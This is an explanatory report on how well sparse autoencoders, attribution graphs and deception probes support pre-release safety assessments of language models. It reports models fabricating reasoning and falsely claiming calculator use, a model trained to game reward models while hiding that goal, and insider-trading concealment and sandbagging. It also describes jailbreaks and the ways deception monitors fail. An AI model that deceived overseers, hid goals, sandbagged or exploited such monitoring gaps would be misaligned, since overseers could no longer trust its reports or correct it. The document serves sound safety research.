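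The evidence on how SAEs build their dictionaries gives little support for treating a dictionary as a complete inventory of a model's features. Release assessors would often like to treat it as one, because they could then rule out deception or hidden loyalties by searching it.

### Splitting, absorption and unstable features

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, one feature often splits into several. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for "bank" splits usefully into investment banks and river banks. It may also split into features that merely detect the word "bank" in any context. The number of features related to a concept is therefore a poor guide to how the model organises it.

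Absorption is more worrying for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector. Chanin and colleagues studied a case in which a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead and has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and an activation contains each at strength 1. Using both adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between them, at strength $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always starts with S, merging the two lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction less accurate.

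A feature labelled "deception" could fail in the same way on one kind of deception, and its label score might barely drop if that kind were rare in the test passages. Researchers can check for absorption by training a probe for the same concept and finding inputs where the probe detects the concept but the feature does not activate. This requires labelled examples, so they must already know which concept they are testing for.

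Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn substantially different dictionaries when they start from different random weights. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary much more.

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well but give an assessor mostly different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with one in the reference SAE and counted a strict match only when the two directions were close. Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference. But for one common type of SAE on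 Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

The instability also has a milder interpretation. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur from seed to seed. The features found with different seeds may therefore be different axes for the same subspaces. If so, a claim that the model represents a topic somewhere in a given subspace could be reproducible even though a claim about one numbered feature is not. An assessor who relies on a single feature should at least retrain the SAE with a different seed and check whether the feature recurs.

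### Tests with known features and random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity.

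When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in about one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

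This matters for claims that something is absent from a model, because a hidden objective or a backdoor would probably be active only rarely, and these SAEs found almost none of the rare features. The artificial activations are simpler than real ones in some ways, since their features are uncorrelated, and harder in others, since they have 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions. The recovery rates therefore can't be applied to a production model. But the result shows that an SAE can explain most of the variation in its data and still miss most of the features.

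Standard evaluations might not reveal such a failure. *SAEBench* (2025) collects eight kinds of test, covering reconstruction, automatic labels, absorption, the removal of unwanted knowledge and several forms of detection and editing. Korznikov and colleagues used some of the same measures to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had one component largely fixed at random values. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting points. In another, they could move only within a fixed angle of those starting points. In a third, the random component was the encoder, which determines which texts activate each feature. The language models themselves were trained normally.

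| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these scores measured whether an SAE had found the model's own features, making parts of the SAE random should have lowered them much more. The gap may understate what training contributes, because directions that can move within a limit can still learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. Even so, good label scores alone don't show that an SAE's features are more meaningful than partly random ones. It is practical to include this comparison in a report, since each SAE took about 12 hours to train on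 one graphics processor.

Ghosh and colleagues' results also suggest that the scores measure different things. SAEs trained on a tenth of the data or less sometimes beat the reference on labels, absorption and editing. Training on the most varied activations instead of a random sample raised label scores in 79% of comparisons but generally made reconstruction worse. Barez and colleagues similarly report from *SAEBench* that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve performance on practical tasks.

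### Comparisons with simpler methods

To test whether SAEs were useful, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task that people outside the field care about, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were new to the classifiers and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for a dangerous sentence in capital letters.

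On the new jailbreaks, the linear probe scored above 0.999, meaning that it almost always ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The best single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team had expected SAEs to do well because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidents of the training data than a linear probe, which uses the whole activation.

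Another of their experiments examined what the SAE's reconstructions leave out. The team trained one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. Using the reconstructions lowered performance by only 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on new kinds, more than 25 times as much. The SAE had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, and losing it reduced performance most on inputs unlike the training data.

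Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAEs fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Alternatively, the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. An assessor who finds no feature for harmful intent faces the same uncertainty. In this case, the probe shows that the model's activations did contain the information.

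Other groups reached similar results, which makes it less likely that the one failed task was bad luck. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on many datasets. Smith and colleagues, who describe the work as a parallel study, report that the SAE-based classifiers did better only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong or perhaps when data were scarce. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods, but promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

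In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They sampled 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAEs for each of four places in two Gemma models. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, which requires only labelled examples. For steering, a judge model rated how well each response included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

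SAEs did poorly at steering in *AxBench* partly because the automatic labels often pointed to the wrong features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs then steered better than *AxBench* had suggested. They came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but remained below prompting.

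The rebuttal has limits. Jørgensen and Hansen filtered out features that scored badly on an existing measure of steering ability and kept the 50 best remaining matches, so their result describes selected features rather than typical ones. Their pipeline also needs labelled data, which removes much of the SAE's advantage over a probe. Prompting is a less relevant comparison in a release assessment, where assessors use steering to test a claim about the model's internals. The mislabelling is more serious, because an assessor who trusts an automatic label may run a careful intervention on the wrong concept.

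### Discovery and current use

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts, when they found features that seemed to indicate whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. They tested this by steering the model with these features, which could make it invent an answer where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" in reply to a simple question. The features' labels alone would have been weak evidence that the model keeps track of what it knows, but the steering results confirmed a prediction about its visible behaviour.

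Google DeepMind's team describes this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, and calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. The team also credits SAEs with helping to extract a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, and with revealing that models plan ahead. These successes don't show how often a similar search would miss something that was there, which researchers need models with known defects to measure.

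SAEs can also find faults in the data behind other evidence. While preparing their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts appeared to detect question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. A probe trained on those data could have scored well by checking punctuation, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem using probes alone. The team cleaned the data before the comparison, so the probe's excellent score is partly due to the SAE. In their parallel study, however, Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults with simpler methods, such as reading the texts on which a probe responds most strongly.

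In a few cases, SAEs have worked better than the alternatives for controlling a model. Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns, in its code. Smith and colleagues regard this as a somewhat niche success, since "is a regular expression" is an unusually well-defined concept, and the concepts that matter in a release decision are rarely so clear.

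In 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept using SAEs as a tool. It later advised using them for exploration, then building a dataset once researchers have a specific concept to study. The DeepMind team says SAEs did no better than simpler steering vectors in Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fits this advice. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. They ask researchers who use SAEs to report how many features never activate and how many reappear when the SAE is trained with a different random seed, and to describe the dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition.

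This suggests that SAEs should have a fairly modest role in a developer's release assessment. Searching the dictionary can reveal an unexpected feature, such as one that is active when the model seems to treat a prompt as a test. Researchers can then write new prompts, train a probe, and intervene to see whether the feature affects behaviour. If it does, the finding rests on those later tests, and it no longer matters much whether the SAE's dictionary was complete. If the search finds nothing, the developer has much less to report. Most of the published comparisons come from Gemma and Llama models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the case for SAEs in a much larger production model has to rest on results from that model.

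Researchers are working on these weaknesses. Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss and have substantially reduced absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that 25 to 50 million tokens are often enough for good reconstruction, which could make it easier to train a new SAE for each checkpoint, although the developer would still have to check which features recur. A more radical approach fine-tunes the language model together with its SAE and forces the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. In principle this makes the decomposition unique, which would remove much of the ambiguity between seeds. But it also changes the model, so the result would apply to a production model only if the developer released the fine-tuned version.

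Even a perfect dictionary would describe activations at only one place in the network, so it would not show how one feature leads to another as the model produces an answer. Researchers trace those steps with a related tool, the transcoder, which learns features that link an MLP's input to its output.

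## What attribution graphs can establish

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as a model produced its output for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that later work has built on. The team developed it at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and, in a companion paper, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The graph describes a partly rebuilt copy of the network, so it is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it there.

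### From transcoders to a replacement model

Because a transcoder imitates an MLP, using only a few active features at a time, researchers can put it in the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature strengths and the imitation of that layer's MLP output are

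$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real MLP output, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Replacing every MLP in this way gives the replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. It predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement whose prediction differs from the original's on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining any particular output.

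The researchers therefore adjust the copy to one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream, and hold both fixed in the copy. They then add error nodes, each of which is the difference, at one layer and one token, between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the adjusted copy, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The construction guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

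### Edges and the unexplained share

The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next tokens. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, each node's effect on a later feature's input is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every linear route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The incoming edges add up to the target's input before its threshold.

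Suppose a source feature has activation 2.0 and its edge to a target has weight 0.6, so it contributes 1.2 to the target. Another feature contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes 0.8. The target receives 2.5 in total, and the 32% that comes from the error node is unexplained.

Suppose the target is a "harmful request" feature and the source represents a dangerous combination of chemicals. An assessor wants to claim that the model refused because it recognised the danger. The graph supports part of this claim, since the source made the largest contribution and removing it should lower the target's input to 1.3. But the error node may stand for anything the transcoder failed to capture, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. The two known features supply only 1.7, so if the target's threshold were 2.0, they could not have activated it without the error node. The assessor would then have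 no basis for expecting the model to refuse another prompt that mentions the same chemicals.

The share of influence lost to error nodes grows with each step in a chain. If error nodes supply 32% of the input at each of three successive steps, only $0.68^3$, or about 31%, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use separate scores for single steps and whole paths. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. Both scores use absolute values because negative edges could otherwise cancel positive ones.

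For one graph from the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37, probably because per-layer transcoders produce longer chains, with more steps where errors can arise. An assessor who reports only completeness would miss most of the difference between the two methods.

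Sometimes an attribution graph leaves nearly everything unexplained. The researchers used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders imitate the MLPs worst on text unlike their training data, and attackers are likely to look for weaknesses using such text.

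### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. The default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while a more readable one with 55 nodes had 0.70. Pruning also removes influences that are weak on one prompt but might decide the output on another.

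Next, researchers label the remaining features and group those with similar roles. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three of its features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and the researchers treat them as one because only the initial D matters here. They tried to group features automatically, but no method covered everything they needed.

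Someone else might group the features differently and reach a somewhat different explanation. In the Haiku study, the researchers chose the groups before measuring any intervention, to avoid fitting them to the results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an automated alternative with a useful control. The control compares intervening on a labelled group with intervening on an equal number of random features from the same layers but outside the groups. If both interventions had the same effect, the label would explain very little.

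### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found both routes in the model's attribution graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

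The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals. In the most informative test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

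The swap is strong evidence because the two-step account predicts one particular wrong answer, the capital of California. General damage to the network could easily have stopped the model from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to produce that answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder but the effect shows up in the original model's output. The intervention is therefore mechanistic evidence about Haiku, though it doesn't establish how often Haiku uses two steps when a memorised shortcut is available.

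### Invented calculations and a hidden goal

The same method can sometimes reveal that a model's written reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly, but they told it that a person had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, features for 4 and 5 led to a feature for dividing one by the other, which showed that Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a cosine that would produce it.

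When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. They also predicted that the model's written calculation would change with the suggested answer, and it consistently did. In a comparison problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the model always ended with the right answer whatever the person suggested. Anyone with access to the model could repeat this behavioural test without examining the model's internals.

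When there was no suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing. But they could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed. They had also chosen these problems with a clear idea of what they might find, which an assessor reading thousands of transcripts would usually lack.

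Another case is closer to what release assessors fear. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to keep this goal secret. For instance, the graders supposedly preferred answers that urged people to vote or to call 9-1-1. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tested. When they removed the chat format but kept the text, it was active on only one. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

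| Behaviour | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an unrequested rhyme about a poem just written | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

This supports the claim that the hidden goal influenced answers even when nobody mentioned it. But another habit, recommending chocolate in recipes, depended mostly on routes that bypassed the bias features, so the goal was only part of the explanation. The researchers knew about the goal beforehand, so their result shows only that an attribution graph can trace a known goal's effects, which is easier than discovering the goal.

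### The success rate and the strength of the tests

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, and they write that even in those, the graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For example, they found planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder lacked the relevant features.

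They conclude that, in a safety case, a search that finds nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for example, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of a particular hidden problem, and that the search would find it a quarter of the time if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still $0.075/0.975$, or about 7.7%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, and the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight, also a quarter, is not an estimate of it.

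Some interventions also provide stronger evidence than others. If a graph contains an edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A in the usual way will almost always weaken B, because the method holds most of what lies between them fixed. It is stronger evidence if the later steps, and especially the model's output, also change as predicted. Researchers often have to set features to a negative multiple of their original value before the output changes, and they usually pick the range of layers where the effect is largest. They suspect that such large changes are necessary because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

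Some predictions from attribution graphs fail. Haiku has "unknown name" features that seem to make it decline questions about people it doesn't recognise, but activating them was not enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan. A release assessment should report such failures and the strength of each intervention, because reporting only the successes makes the account look more complete than it is.

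### Attention patterns

Freezing attention makes the edges easy to calculate, but the graph then doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph attributes this to the earlier word "Sally", which is true but unhelpful. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B, but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

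Freezing attention can reverse the result of a safety test. One jailbreak spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of other words. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence, and the graph suggested that features for starting a new sentence helped trigger the refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues switched these features off with attention frozen, the model refused more directly. When they let the attention patterns change in response, it kept complying. The second result is the relevant one for deciding whether to release a model, because attention is not frozen when the model is in use.

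Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. An attention head decides how much token $q$ should draw on an earlier token $k$ by computing a score from the two activations. If each activation is roughly a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, the score splits into pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j$$

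The largest terms indicate which features attracted the head's attention. On the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features near option B. Weakening those features there and adding them to another option changed the model's answer, which supports a mechanism that was only a guess in the earlier study.

The extension has its own limitations. To track individual heads, the researchers switched from transcoders to SAEs at every layer. Edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, and may describe only a very narrow range of inputs around the prompt. How much attention a token receives also depends on how its score compares with those of other tokens, and the method doesn't automatically show why the other tokens received little attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores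 differently and also calculates how much of each score remains unexplained, which an assessor would want to know for every important head.

### Whether the stand-in computes the same way

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs through a different computation. When Haiku's team compared the two kinds of transcoder on "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version had a chain of seven Copenhagen steps. In place of that chain, the cross-layer version had features only in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

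Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness more broadly on the 18-layer model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. They also perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged substantially over later layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

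Attribution graphs are most reliable for short steps, but many safety claims concern long chains, from a detail in the prompt through an inference to a decision. Researchers can partly make up for this by testing the final output directly, as they did with Sacramento.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder that relies on shortcuts may fail on unfamiliar data. It describes a possible remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match both the MLP's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly. This should improve predictions about small interventions, though it would not guarantee that the transcoder and the MLP respond the same way to large ones.

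Fidelity scores from other models vary widely. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter network predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The score for the 18-layer model was 50%, but Ameisen and colleagues had excluded prompts with confident answers, where agreement is easier. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced all of them. As with SAEs, an assessor needs scores from the production model itself, on prompts like the ones under investigation.

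### Open tools and wider claims

Outside researchers can now build attribution graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski that computes graphs, displays them and runs interventions. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability. *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Others have adapted the method to models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4b-it, though human experts still derived the final circuit.

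These replications show that the method works outside Anthropic, but they don't confirm the findings about Haiku, whose weights are not public. The method also takes more computation for larger models. Training a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B with CLT-Forge took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 processor-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. A developer could supply enough computing power for a much larger model, but might have to repeat some of the training for each new checkpoint.

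Human time is harder to scale. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader usually understands a graph within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that nobody can do this for a model that people use billions of times a day. A developer could instead reserve the method for a few serious incidents. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes graphs for many reasoning steps and looks for structural patterns that predict errors. If such patterns held up on new prompts, developers could use them to flag suspicious outputs without reading every graph, though the patterns might not explain the errors.

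Researchers have also tried to describe connections that hold across prompts. A transcoder has fixed weights between its features, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter out these weights by checking which features occur together in a sample of text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the result then depends on the sample. The filtering could easily remove a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears.

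The approach worked best on two-digit addition, where the researchers could examine all 10,000 possible problems. They found that Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, then combines them. They had mislabelled some of the addition features when they relied on text examples alone, and they expect this problem to be worse for features that represent subtly different kinds of refusal. Researchers can't check every possible input in ordinary language. When they looked for a single "say 'during'" feature in Haiku, using twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, no feature was active on all twelve.

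An attribution graph can support a specific explanation, such as that Haiku worked backward from a suggested answer to get its value for a cosine on one prompt. If that explanation is right, changing the suggestion should change the calculation, and a developer can test this on hundreds of similar problems before release. If the prediction holds, the evidence for a wider pattern comes from those tests and covers only the kinds of problem the developer tried. The graph can't support a claim that the model never invents its reasoning or that it will refuse every dangerous request.

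## Probes and readouts, before release and in live use

A probe reveals much less about any single answer than an attribution graph does, but it takes so little compute that it can score every token a production model processes. A developer can run it over thousands of test transcripts and keep it running after release. Readouts, which turn activations into words, are more useful when researchers don't yet know which property to look for.

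### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes an activation $h$ and returns a probability that some property is present:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ contains one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

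To train the probe, researchers collect examples and label each one $y = 1$ if the property is present and $y = 0$ if it is absent. They run the language model on each example, record the activation at one layer, and adjust $w$ and $b$ to lower the average of

$$-y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

In the example above, this loss is 0.20 if the true label is 1 and 1.70 if it is 0, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes. Training doesn't change the language model. Since an answer has many tokens, researchers must also decide how to combine the token scores, for example by averaging them or taking the highest.

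Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random example with the property it is meant to detect than to a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To use the probe, they also need a threshold score above which it flags text. They commonly choose one that flags 1% of harmless text, then measure how many bad cases it catches. A probe with an excellent AUROC can still perform badly if the threshold is poorly chosen.

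### A probe for deception

A probe can learn any difference between its two groups of examples, including ones the researchers never noticed. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to limit this problem in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). To detect an intention to deceive, they paired each factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. They also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained on activations from fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false. It therefore had to distinguish the groups by the effect of the instruction.

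They then tested the probe on richer scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on tests like these. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive answers.

The detection rate depended on an error in the code. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the harmless answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole-answer scores, detection in the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

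If the probe found no real deception in 10,000 test transcripts, this correction would raise the upper limit on the rate of deception from about 0.031% to 0.041%. Both limits hold only if the probe catches other kinds of deception as well as it catches the kind in the test.

### Transfer to other kinds of deception

That assumption is doubtful. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. With the original instructions, the probe scored 0.518 on sandbagging, close to chance. It scored 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Training with instructions about lying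 under pressure raised this score to 0.697.

The activations probably contained the relevant information. When the researchers trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Some of that success may come from quirks of the datasets, but the result suggests that the main problem was finding a direction that works across different kinds of deception. The researchers recommend that developers decide which kind they are worried about and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a known risk, but a developer can't do it for a hidden objective that nobody has thought of.

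Some probes seem to measure obedience instead of honesty. In one test from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, a version of the 2025 deception probe scored 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5.

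The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The same probe scored 0.862 when the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, but it could have done this by recognising the prompt. When both true and false answers followed the character's prompt, it scored 0.438. Von Klinski and colleagues count playing a flat-earther as lying because users receive the same false statement either way, though this is debatable.

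They largely fixed the problem by adding training questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that the probe could no longer use obedience as a sign of truth. The new probe scored 0.976 on Llama in the harder character test and at least 0.900 on all three models they studied. There may be other false cues they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for such cues almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 in the harder character test.

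Cooney and colleagues tested the 2025 probe design on 31 open models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was about 0.84, and the probe tended to do better on more capable models. But its accuracy fell to near chance on models the researchers had trained to lie. It was also about 0.5 on a model that had only been told to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training was not the only cause.

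A different probe, which reads the model's activation as the model answers "did you lie?", reached 0.85 on that last test. Cooney and colleagues think such detectors could be useful alongside other auditing tools, but conclude that current ones can't support a high-confidence claim about what a model believes. A developer would need such a claim to rule out a hidden goal.

### Controls for probes

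These failures suggest that developers should test a probe on kinds of deception absent from its training data before relying on it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one such test, in which researchers train a probe on lies that the system prompt requested and score it on three other kinds. Honest and deceptive examples should also share the same prompts wherever possible, and some tests should reverse likely false cues such as obedience.

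The labels need checking too. A false answer is a lie only if the model has the correct information, so researchers often require a correct answer to the same question under a neutral prompt. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated check on one dataset of Llama answers and disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. A probe can't be expected to score well on labels like these, and one that does may have learned the labelling errors.

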